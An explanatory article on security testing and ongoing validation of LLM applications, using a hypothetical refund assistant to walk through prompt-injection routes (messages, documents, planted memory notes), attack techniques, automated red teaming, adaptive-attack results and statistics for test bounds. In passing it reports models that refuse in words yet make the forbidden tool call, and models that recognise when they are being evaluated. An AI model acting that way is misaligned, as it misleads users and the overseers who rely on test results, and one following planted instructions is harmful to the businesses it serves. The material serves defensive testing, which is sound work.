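# Combining security testing with ongoing validation to assure LLM-based applications

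## What assurance means for an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a given text one piece at a time. Companies build LLMs into products that answer customers, search records, write code and move money. An LLM application is the whole product, made up of the model and its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and user interface. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements in a stated use.

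An organisation can gain much of its confidence in conventional software before release, because an unaltered program keeps behaving as it did in testing. This is less true of an LLM application, because its model, documents and memory may all change after release, as may attackers' methods. Organisations therefore combine security testing with ongoing validation. Security testing means deliberately trying to make the application break its security requirements, before release and again later. Ongoing validation means repeatedly checking after release that the application, and the policies and processes around it, still suit the intended use.

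### The parts of an application

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's refund assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day. It reads customers' e-mails and the retailer's policy documents, issues refunds of up to $200, and stores notes on the cases it has solved.

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. An input filter first screens the message for problematic or sensitive content. The application then assembles the text for the model: the system prompt (the retailer's standing instructions), the customer's message, a passage on damaged goods that a search component retrieved from the policy documents, a stored note on a similar case, and a description of the available tools. The model continues this text with a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order. Ordinary program code reads the request, runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model runs again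 and produces a second request, to refund $60. An output filter checks that request before the payment tool carries it out. The model then runs a last time to produce the reply to the customer, and the application saves a note on the case.

The same components appear in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that also uses a refund dispute as its running example, write the cycle as a loop:

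S → Y → A → O → S′

The current state S consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory and retrieved material, the tools, and the condition of the outside world. The model generates an output Y from S. Program code parses Y into an action A, the environment returns an observation O, and the application updates its state to S′. The model performs only the step from S to Y. The rest of the loop belongs to the application, and an attacker can use any part of it. For instance, a false note planted in the assistant's memory could influence a refund weeks later.

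### The claim, and the words for checking it

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do what its owners intend and create no unacceptable risks, over its whole life, as long as it stays within the scope set for it. This definition allows acceptable risks and covers only declared uses. Under the framework, any declaration of assurance also depends on continuing work to maintain it after release. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology puts more emphasis on communication. Its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system meets relevant criteria.

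Confidence must be in a specific claim, and for the refund assistant the main claim is that fewer than 1% of attack attempts obtain an improper refund, meaning one that the retailer's policy does not allow. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 daily conversations are attacks, each counted as one attempt. At a success rate of exactly 1%, the retailer would pay one improper refund every ten days on average. With the $200 limit and one refund per successful attack, the average loss would be at most $20 a day, or $7,300 a year. The claim can be true even if the retailer finds that loss unacceptable. Because attacks make up only a thousandth of the traffic, good average figures for customer service are almost no evidence for the claim.

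Evaluation, testing, verification and validation are all words for checking such a claim, and they overlap in everyday use. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a standard on the subject, uses evaluation as the umbrella term for any documented determination of how far a system meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure that measures particular characteristics. Verification is evaluation to establish whether a system meets its specification, and validation is evaluation to establish whether it meets the requirements of its intended use.

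A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the retailer's specification requires the assistant to pay a refund claim whenever the order record contains a damage report. Testers find that the assistant pays every such claim and refuses all others, which verifies it against the specification. But if customers can file damage reports through a web form that nobody checks, anyone can get an improper refund by filling in the form first. The assistant then meets its specification but fails validation because it is unfit for use. NIST points out that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements. A company that supplies the model to thousands of customers has little of that knowledge, so the retailer cannot leave validation to the supplier.

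Sources use the word "test" differently. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a strategy paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, reserves "test" for a single check that passes or fails, and calls a score over many cases an "evaluation". By those definitions, a batch of simulated attacks on the refund assistant would be an evaluation, whereas NIST would call it a test. NIST's sense fits security work better because the result of a security test is so often a rate, but NIST was still asking for comments on the definitions when it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* as a draft in August 2026.

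### Why the same input can give different outputs

The result is a rate partly because an LLM application may respond differently when a tester repeats the same attack. One reason is that models generate text by random sampling. At each step, the model computes a score z_i for every token i (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. A component called the decoder then draws one token according to these probabilities.

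Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a support agent that has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 63.7%, escalates the case with 20.2%, asks a clarifying question with 14.2% and denies the request with 1.9%. The probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at temperature 2. In a plain chatbot, the draw may change no more than a phrase, but in an application with tools it can change the action, and the result of that action affects every later step. If each of the refund assistant's 10,000 daily conversations reached this choice once at temperature 1, the assistant would deny about 190 requests a day, but a tester who tried the request once would probably not see a denial.

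An LLM can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause is the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking and change the rest of the answer. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* recounts that the lab's researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers, which matched only for the first 102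 tokens. Developers still assume that output is repeatable, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) lists regression suites, the collections of old tests they rerun after each change, among the practices that rely on this assumption.

Engineers can remove this cause. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems with specially written arithmetic routines that gave bit-for-bit identical outputs regardless of the batch. That helps testers reproduce a failure, but it does not make a passed test apply to more cases. An attacker can still create a new input by rewording a message, and the order database and policy documents can still change. IMDA advises testers to run at least some of their tests several times, and warns that results that vary widely between runs may not support a confident conclusion.

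### Why a test of the model does not cover the application

Much published testing concerns models on their own. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) criticises this focus and adds that connecting a model to existing data, processes and systems creates more points of failure. The report covers a project that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

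*Mind the GAP* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on security. It compared what models wrote with what they did when they had tools. Some models refused a forbidden request in their text but attempted the forbidden tool call anyway. The researchers found 219 such cases even under system prompts that stressed safety. A refund assistant with this fault could tell a customer that it had refused a refund and still issue the money, and a test that graded only the wording of replies would score it as safe. A model's measured safety under neutral instructions could also be 57 percentage points higher or lower than under different instructions. Since each application has its own system prompt, a score for the bare model may greatly overstate or understate the application's safety.

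Components that work separately can also fail together. Badagi and colleagues describe a search component that returns accurate documents and a model that writes sound prose, but together they produce a false answer. A correct answer can also hide a fault. IMDA describes an application that answers correctly even though its search component retrieved irrelevant documents. IMDA therefore recommends testing the application as a whole and then its components, either in isolation or by switching one off and observing what changes.

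Tests of models are still useful for choosing between them. An application may well be safer than the model inside it, because a limit in the payment tool stops an oversized refund regardless of the model's output. But the claim about the refund assistant concerns money that leaves the retailer's account, and only a test that includes the payment path can measure that.

### Four senses of "keeps learning"

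The common claim that an AI product "keeps learning" after release covers four different changes. An ordinary conversation directly causes only one of them.

In the narrow sense, learning means retraining or fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on new data and so change its internal numbers, called weights. Kapusta and colleagues distinguish periodic retraining from online learning, in which a system updates itself as it operates, and treat both as reasons to test again. For example, the retailer might fine-tune its model on last year's refund decisions. That would be comparatively easy to notice because it would be a deliberate project with a date and a person in charge.

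Stored memory, by contrast, leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the refund assistant saves a note on a solved case, later conversations include that note in the text the model receives. The assistant's behaviour can therefore shift a little with every case, without any decision by the staff. A mistake in a note may also spread, because each similar case can retrieve the note.

The third sense concerns documents. Retrieval keeps knowledge outside the model, so an employee who edits the returns policy in the morning changes the assistant's answers the same morning. This is the main attraction of the design, but it also means that people outside the AI team, who may not even know that the assistant reads their files, can change how it behaves.

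Finally, the supplier may update the model. Many applications call their model over the internet by a product name, and *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that cloud providers may silently put a new version or a fine-tuned variant behind the same name. Badagi and colleagues warn that one such update can alter behaviour across every prompt in an application. In this case the retailer has changed nothing and may have no record of the update.

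A test result therefore applies to one configuration, meaning the exact combination of model version, instructions, data, memory, tools and settings that the testers examined. NIST calls evaluation results time-bound in general and considers this especially true of AI, where both the system and its surroundings can change. The refund assistant adds notes to its memory all day, so its configuration starts to differ from the tested one within hours of release. Most of those differences will be harmless, but the original test cannot show which.

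### The assurance loop

Traditional security assurance, according to *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026), assumes that a control (any technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a risk) behaves stably enough for an earlier assessment to remain valid. Where that assumption fails, the work has to run in a loop:

1. **State the claim and the intended use.** The retailer writes down who may use the assistant and for what, and commits itself to the figure of fewer than 1%.
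2. **Test.** Testers attack the configuration that the retailer means to release, and record how often they obtain an improper refund.
3. **Release.** The retailer puts that configuration into use, with whatever limits the test results call for.
4. **Check processes and behaviour.** Staff confirm that people follow the rules around the assistant, such as who may edit the policy documents, and they monitor what it does with real customers.
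5. **Update the verdict.** Reviewers combine the new evidence with the old, usually in an assurance case, a structured argument that links the claim to its evidence.
6. **Decide.** Someone with the authority to do so continues the use, adds safeguards, restricts the assistant or withdraws it. A change to the assistant or its use sends the work back to an earlier step.

Kapusta and colleagues divide similar work into three phases, which are preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. In the last phase, activities run continuously, periodically or when an event triggers them, rather than in a fixed sequence. DSIT maps nine kinds of technique, from impact assessment to performance testing, onto the stages of a system's life. Live operation is the only stage at which all nine apply.

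Combining security testing with ongoing validation draws on older practices. Software assurance contributed the idea of a level of confidence, short of proof, that a program is free of vulnerabilities and works as intended. Continuous security monitoring added the practice of rechecking controls on running systems. Grzelak, Olive and Pande (2025), in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, describe the aim at Google as confidence that software "continues to run securely" once its developers have built it securely. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide, extended this practice to managing AI. Its provision Govern 1.5 calls for organisations to plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review, assign the responsibilities and decide how often to review.

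## Security testing before release

A test campaign is a planned series of attacks on one configuration of an application. The order of the work matters because testers who attack before mapping the application will probably try little beyond the chat window, and a company that sets its pass mark after seeing the scores can choose one the application has already met. IMDA's Starter Kit arranges the work in three steps: identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, test for those risks, and analyse the results. It assumes that the application, including its filters, is finished but not yet available to the public.

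### Mapping the application

The map lists what an attacker might want, where an attacker's text can enter, and what the application has permission to do. In the refund assistant, the obvious target is the retailer's money, followed by customers' addresses and order histories. Text can enter through customers' messages, policy documents that employees edit, case notes that the assistant writes partly in customers' words, and unchecked damage reports that a web form adds to the order record. The assistant has permission to look up orders, pay up to $200 and save notes.

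Such a map gives a rough idea of how much testing an application needs. IMDA rates a risk as more severe when the application faces the public or connects to other systems, and as more likely when it accepts free text or acts without human oversight. The refund assistant meets all of these conditions, but a tool that drafts product descriptions for an employee to correct meets almost none of them and could reasonably get a much shorter testing campaign.

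### Choosing the threats

The Starter Kit covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are designed to override the application's safety mechanisms. The last two are security risks. The other three can occur without an attacker, but an attacker can sometimes exploit them. For example, an assistant that gets the returns period wrong has a reliability fault, which becomes a security problem if a customer notices it and uses it to claim repeated refunds.

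Testers can choose which risks to test by removing irrelevant ones from a general catalogue, or by asking what would hurt the business most. IMDA describes how CREX, a start-up whose software produces carbon reports for hotels, put wrong emissions figures first. CREX then added manipulation by people who want a report of zero emissions, and leaks of clients' data. By the same reasoning, the retailer would put improper refunds first and disclosure of other customers' data second.

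IMDA calls testing for adversarial prompts necessary but insufficient, because an application may also suffer from poisoned data, hidden backdoors, insecure connections and ordinary software vulnerabilities. The best-known list covering a wider range of risks is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August 2026. The list below uses the risk names given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, with an example of what each risk could mean for the refund assistant.

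| Risk on the 2026 list | What testers could check in the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Whether instructions in a message, document or note lead to a payment |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Whether one customer can obtain another's address or orders |
| Excessive agency | Whether the assistant can do more than its job requires, such as refunding the same order twice |
| Supply chain risks | Where the model, code libraries and outside tools came from, and whether anyone has altered them |
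| Data and model poisoning | Whether false records in training or reference data change its decisions |
| Unbounded consumption | Whether a few users can run up large bills or slow the service |
| Misinformation | Whether it invents refund rules |
| Hidden context exposure | Whether it reveals its system prompt or other text that customers should not see |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Whether the search component returns documents that the customer has no right to see |
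| Improper output handling | Whether another program runs text from the model without checking it |

The Starter Kit has tests for prompt injection, disclosure and misinformation, and it treats the system prompt as something that might leak. It also suggests marking some records as confidential and checking whether the search component retrieves them. Conventional security work has to cover most of the other risks. The most important gap is excessive agency, because IMDA leaves methods for testing agents to a later edition. Agents are applications that take actions through tools, such as an assistant that pays refunds.

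Excessive agency now ranks third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list. In OWASP's September announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, explains that the 2025 edition captured what practitioners were seeing, while the 2026 edition checked their judgement against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, adds that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Incident records omit attacks that nobody noticed, but a ranking checked against them is still a better starting point for choosing tests than a poll of experts alone.

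### Setting the pass marks

A pass mark, or threshold, is the result the application must achieve. IMDA wants each organisation to set its own before testing, to force a discussion of what is acceptable and to prevent it from changing the standard after seeing the results. Some marks are "hard gates", for harms so severe or irreversible that even a rare failure is unacceptable. Others are comparative, requiring, for instance, that the new version be at least as safe as the old one, or that the application do at least as well as the people who used to do the work. The retailer could find out how often its human staff pay the same false claims, which would show whether 1% is strict or lax.

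A threshold borrowed from elsewhere can mislead. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires safe responses to 95% of them, on the reasoning that most users are benign and no application can resist every creative attack. This may be sensible for a chatbot that only answers questions. But if 5% of the ten daily attacks on the refund assistant succeeded, the retailer would lose up to $36,500 a year, five times the loss at the claimed limit of 1%. For the most serious cases, Litmus requires an investigation after a single failure, whatever the overall score.

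Suppose the retailer adopts its claim of fewer than 1% as one pass mark and, as a second, requires that no attempt obtain a payment above $200 or another customer's address. The retailer may still loosen or tighten these marks after the test, as IMDA allows, if it records its evidence and reasons. An application that passes at 99% may need a tighter mark if the failures in the remaining 1% turn out to be dangerous.

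The retailer also needs to measure how often the assistant refuses honest customers, since an assistant that refuses everyone would have a perfect security score. Testers can submit a small set of legitimate claims and count the refusals.

### Attacking the whole application

IMDA calls this stage output testing. Testers treat the application as a black box and judge it by its outputs. Each attack combines a goal, such as an improper refund, with a technique for achieving it. Techniques include telling the model to disregard its instructions, disguising a request in code or an uncommon language, framing it as fiction, burying it in a mass of other text, applying emotional pressure, and approaching the goal gradually over a long conversation. Pairing one goal with many techniques shows which techniques the application resists.

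Indirect prompt injection needs a different test set-up because the user may not be the attacker. Testers place instructions in a document or record, then send an ordinary request that causes the application to read it. A sound application treats the planted text as information and carries on with the user's request. If testers cannot easily change the real source, they can insert the text at the point where the model would receive it, but this does not test whether the source's own protections would have stopped it.

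Testers can save work by using existing attack sets, but these do not always suit the application being tested. IMDA notes that the injection prompts in Meta's CyberSecEval 4 rely on altering the system prompt, so they suit tests of a model better than tests of a finished application. The company Lakera built its PINT set to test the filters that detect attacks. Microsoft's BIPIA is closer to the refund assistant's situation because it combines harmless requests with instructions planted in outside material. None of these sets contains the retailer's refund rules, so the testers must also write some attacks themselves.

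Security tests usually measure the attack success rate, which depends on how testers define success. Models sometimes refuse a request in their reply but carry it out anyway, so testers of the refund assistant should check the payment ledger as well as the reply. IMDA also distinguishes between whether the attack overrode the original instructions and whether the attacker reached the goal, which a single score would combine. If the model agrees to a $900 refund and the payment tool rejects it, the attack has failed, but the retailer has learned that only the tool prevented the refund.

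Testers often use another LLM as a judge when success depends on the wording of the output, as with disclosure. These judges can be inconsistent, and a very bad score sometimes results from a faulty judge. IMDA therefore recommends starting with a small run and having people review a sample of the judge's verdicts.

Suppose that the retailer's testers make 500 attempts, spread over the four routes on their map, and repeat the same 500 after making repairs:

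| Route | Attempts | Improper refunds, first round | Improper refunds, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' messages | 200 | 4 | 1 |
| Policy documents | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Stored notes | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| Damage reports in the order record | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 30 (6%) | 2 (0.4%) |

The first round fails. Its overall rate of 6% also depends heavily on the mix of attempts. If the testers had made all 500 attempts through customers' messages, where 2% succeeded, they would have reported a rate of about 2% and missed the weakness in the notes. IMDA suggests weighting techniques by how often real users are likely to try them. That is reasonable for estimating average losses, but a determined attacker will look for the weakest route and keep using it, so the rate for each route is more informative than the total.

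### Finding the fault and retesting

Output testing shows that attacks through the notes succeed, but not why, so the testers use component testing to look for the cause. When they switch off the memory, these attacks stop working. When they send the planted notes directly to the input filter, it catches most of them. In the application, the filter never receives the notes because the developers connected it only to customers' messages.

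A filter that inspects an attack can still miss it for different reasons, and the fix depends on the reason. A filter based on fixed patterns may lack the right pattern. One that scores each message for suspicion may score an attack just below its blocking threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch the attack but also block more honest customers. With ten attacks among 10,000 conversations a day, a filter that stops nine of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else would turn away about 100 customers a day to stop nine attacks, most of which would have failed anyway.

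The retailer therefore leaves the filter's level unchanged. It replaces the free-text notes with a few fixed fields, so an attacker cannot write sentences in them, and adds code that rejects any damage report an employee has not confirmed. It also rewrites part of the system prompt.

After such changes, testers need to rerun the whole set, including the legitimate claims. IMDA warns that a new system prompt may fix one class of failure and introduce another. In the example, the second round produces two improper refunds in 500 attempts. The observed rate of 0.4% is below the 1% pass mark, but confidence limits determine how well 500 attempts can show that the true rate is also below it. The two refunds are also worth examining individually, since both could come from a fault that is easy to repair.

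### Four methods of attack

The 500 attempts could come from a fixed list, a program, people or a mixture of these, and the choice affects what testers can discover. IMDA uses "red teaming" to mean probing the content an application produces, including with harmless but confusing requests. In cybersecurity, the term usually covers the whole technical system. Conventional penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into software, accounts and networks, belongs to the cybersecurity tradition.

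| Method | Finds | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Known techniques, and old faults that have returned | New techniques and long conversations | Experts' time to build and update it; each run is cheap |
| Automated red teaming | Variants that work against this particular application | Goals that nobody gave the program, and successes that its judge overlooks | Many model calls, and people to check the judge |
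| Human red teaming | Unexpected routes, and tricks that depend on language, culture or the business | Whatever lies outside the testers' skills and hours | Skilled labour |
| Penetration testing | Faults in code, accounts, permissions and connections | A model that misuses a permission it legitimately holds | Specialists' time |

With a fixed set, the retailer can run the same 500 attacks on two models and compare their scores, but the attacks cannot adapt when a model refuses. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to reveal a common weakness, but if only 1% of such attacks succeed, a set of 50 would more often than not record no successes.

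In automated red teaming, one LLM writes an attack, the application replies, and a judge scores how close the reply came to the attack's goal. The attacking model uses the score to write a better attempt, repeating the process until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. IMDA names Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement and Crescendomation as techniques that have worked in this way. The program can make far more attempts than a person could, but if its judge recognises only rude or dangerous language, it may miss a polite reply that comes with an improper refund.

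People are better than automated tools at noticing that a test is too narrow. For example, a former customer service employee might know that the retailer's staff waive the return of cheap items, and design a fraud around that. The mix of testers also matters. In late 2024, IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence had experts in nine Asian countries probe models for cultural bias in their own languages, and they found bias in everyday use as well as under attack. Although this was not a security exercise, it supports the case for testers who know the language and setting of the intended users. Human testers may also have to read distressing material for hours, a burden seldom included in budgets.

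A sensible campaign runs the fixed set of attacks first, so that people aren't paid to rediscover known weaknesses. Penetration testing can run at the same time, because it mostly examines different parts of the application. The retailer should then add every new successful attack to the fixed set, which makes the next campaign cheaper and harder to pass.

### What adaptive attackers achieve

Adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, using mathematical optimisation, automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time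 against most of them. They had more skill and patience than someone seeking a $200 refund is likely to have, so their success rates are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction. The results are still strong evidence that a low attack success rate on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts.

Agents show a similar gap. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by planting instructions in the material it read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, which red teamers had developed for the test, succeeded 81% of the time. When the institute tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Models generate text by random sampling, so an attack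 that fails once may succeed when repeated.

The largest experiment was a public competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Only about 3% of the attempts succeeded (just over 60,000), but nearly all of the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 tries.

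Suppliers have begun to publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that prompt injection succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, the last figure would have been about 99%. Evidently, some cases withstand repeated attempts while others fail early, so nobody can calculate the rate for many attempts from the rate for one. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, and its rates do not apply to them. A retailer comparing models needs rates for the exact version on offer and the number of attempts each rate covers.

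The refund assistant's claim has the same ambiguity. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, someone who can try ten times has an almost 10% chance of getting an improper refund. Ten such people a day would get about one improper refund daily, whereas the retailer expected one every ten days. The retailer could restate its claim as a success rate per attacker, or limit how many times a customer may try before an employee takes over. The limit is probably the better choice because it also reduces the risk.

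### Why permissions matter as much as wording

If an adaptive attacker gets through, the damage depends on what the application can do. The estimated loss of $7,300 a year assumes one refund per successful attack. If the payment tool enforces the $200 limit on each refund but does not limit the number of refunds, and each successful attacker obtains 50 in one conversation, the annual loss rises to $365,000, even though the attack success rate, the model and the system prompt are unchanged. A rule in the payment tool that allows one refund per order, and only for orders on the customer's own account, would remove most of that exposure.

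Permissions are also easier to test. A tester can bypass the model and send the payment tool requests it should refuse, such as a $201 refund when the limit is $200, a second refund on the same order, or a refund on somebody else's order. The tool is ordinary program code, so a correct refusal is good evidence that it will keep refusing correctly until someone changes the code. A refusal from the model is much weaker evidence. Wording still matters, because a permission has to be wide enough for the assistant to do its job, and within the $200 limit only the model's judgement prevents improper refunds. Wilson, in OWASP's announcement, advises companies to assume that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

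The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 shows that the question of access extends to employees' computers and internal AI tools. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters report on Binance's findings, the attackers first reached an engineer's computer in June through a tampered software tool. In September they compromised a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers.

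Binance has said that the AI tool was part of the attack, but the news reports do not explain how the attackers used it, and the attack may not have involved prompt injection. Most of the attack was conventional. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps, including the abuse of an overly broad permission, needed no AI model (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). In its *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, Binance said it had found no evidence that the wallets' secret keys had leaked. The attackers apparently did not need the keys, because they could submit withdrawals through a service that was already authorized to make them.

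In an example about a medical chatbot, IMDA suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts could be less of a concern because only staff use the application, though it still advises simple tests for internal tools. At Binance, however, the attacker was operating from an employee's computer. Testers of an internal AI tool should therefore run some of their tests from an ordinary employee's account, as if an attacker had taken it over, and record every system and credential the tool lets them reach.

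## What a passed security test shows

The refund assistant met its 1% pass mark with two improper refunds in 500 attempts, but luck could explain that result. If the true rate were 1.2%, the same test would still produce two or fewer improper refunds about 6% of the time. The 95% upper bound, the highest true rate reasonably compatible with the result, is about 1.25%, so the test does not establish the retailer's claim that the true rate is below 1%.

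Suppose the retailer repairs the faults behind those two refunds and makes 600 new attempts, 150 through each of the four routes on its map, and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero, and the number of attempts determines how high it could plausibly be.

### The upper bound after no successes

Let p be the true attack success rate. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

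(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation for n above 30 to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or complications in a series of operations. For the retailer's 600 attempts, the exact formula gives 0.498% and the approximation gives 0.5%.

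| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 50 tries succeeds, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.5%, fewer than one test in twenty of this size would end without a successful attempt. The probability that the rate is below 0.5% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe before the test. The 95% also holds only if the retailer reports every run. At a true rate of 0.5%, a team that ran the 600 attempts ten times on an unchanged assistant would have about a 40% chance of at least one run with no successful attempts.

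Conventions differ too. *Detecting a single event* (Bland, 2013) uses a probability of 2.5%, the usual choice for a two-sided interval, instead of 5%, which raises the retailer's bound to 0.61%. A test report should state which convention it follows.

The retailer can also use the formula to plan how many attempts to run. It needs at least 299 attempts without a success to support a claim that fewer than 1% succeed. With 600 attempts, one success would still support the claim, since the bound would be 0.79%, but two would raise the bound to just above 1%.

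### Repeated attempts

If each try succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes k independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the bound of 0.5%, 50 tries give an attacker about a 22% chance of succeeding. This figure is pessimistic, because the true rate may be far below the bound, but the clean test cannot rule it out.

Substituting the bound into the formula gives 1 − 0.05^(k/n), so the result depends only on the ratio of the attacker's tries (k) to the testers' (n). An attacker with as many tries as the testers had could have a 95% chance of success. The retailer would need about 2,900 clean attempts to bring the figure for 50 tries down to 5%. Limiting each customer to ten tries would give the same 5% with the 600 clean attempts it already has, and would probably cost much less.

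### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the 600 attempts are independent draws from the attacks the assistant will face. Real test sets seldom meet this assumption, even approximately.

Attempts often resemble one another. Suppose the testers had 30 ideas and wrote each in 20 different wordings. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the test contains only 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the bound rises from 0.5% to 9.5%. For cases in between, survey statisticians estimate an effective number of attempts:

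n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of wordings per idea, and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. Even a ρ of 0.1 makes the 600 attempts equivalent to about 207 independent ones and raises the bound to 1.4%, which is too high to support the retailer's claim. The retailer cannot estimate ρ from a clean test, because all the results are the same, so it would have to use its first round, which had 30 successes.

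Attackers also learn from failed attempts. If a customer starts with a 0.5% chance and each failure adds a tenth of a percentage point, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 78%, compared with 22% if the chance stays at 0.5%. This rate of learning is invented, but it is slow compared with the experiments in which adaptive attackers broke most of the defences they faced. Differences between attacks can lower the chance of success. If one attack in 200 always works and the rest never do, the average rate is still 0.5%, but a customer who picks one attack at random and repeats it 50 times has a 0.5% chance of success rather than 22%.

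The bound of 0.5% applies to an attacker who spreads attempts evenly over the four routes, as the testers did. The retailer tested damage reports only 150 times, so the bound for an attacker who uses only that route is 2%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But averaging the four separate bounds would give 2% for the whole assistant, four times what the combined data support, so the retailer should not assume the worst for every route at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes more generally that the pessimism of such bounds compounds when analysts combine them. Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use, as Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), so good behaviour under test may not carry over to customers.

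### Correcting for grading errors

A clean result may mean only that the grader missed the successes. Two figures describe a grader, whether a person or a model. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and specificity (Sp) is the share of real failures that it correctly records as failures. The measured rate mixes the recognised successes with the false alarms:

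measured rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (measured rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose an LLM judge grades 600 attempts to obtain other customers' addresses and flags nine as successful, a measured rate of 1.5%. If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, the rate corrected for its errors is 0.63%. People can read the nine flagged conversations and remove the false alarms. Missed successes are harder to find because they are among the other 591 conversations.

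If a test reports no successes and the judge raises no false alarms, the correction divides the upper bound by the judge's sensitivity. The retailer's bound rises from 0.5% to 0.62% if the judge detects 80% of successes, and to almost exactly 1% if it detects half, which leaves no margin below the claimed limit.

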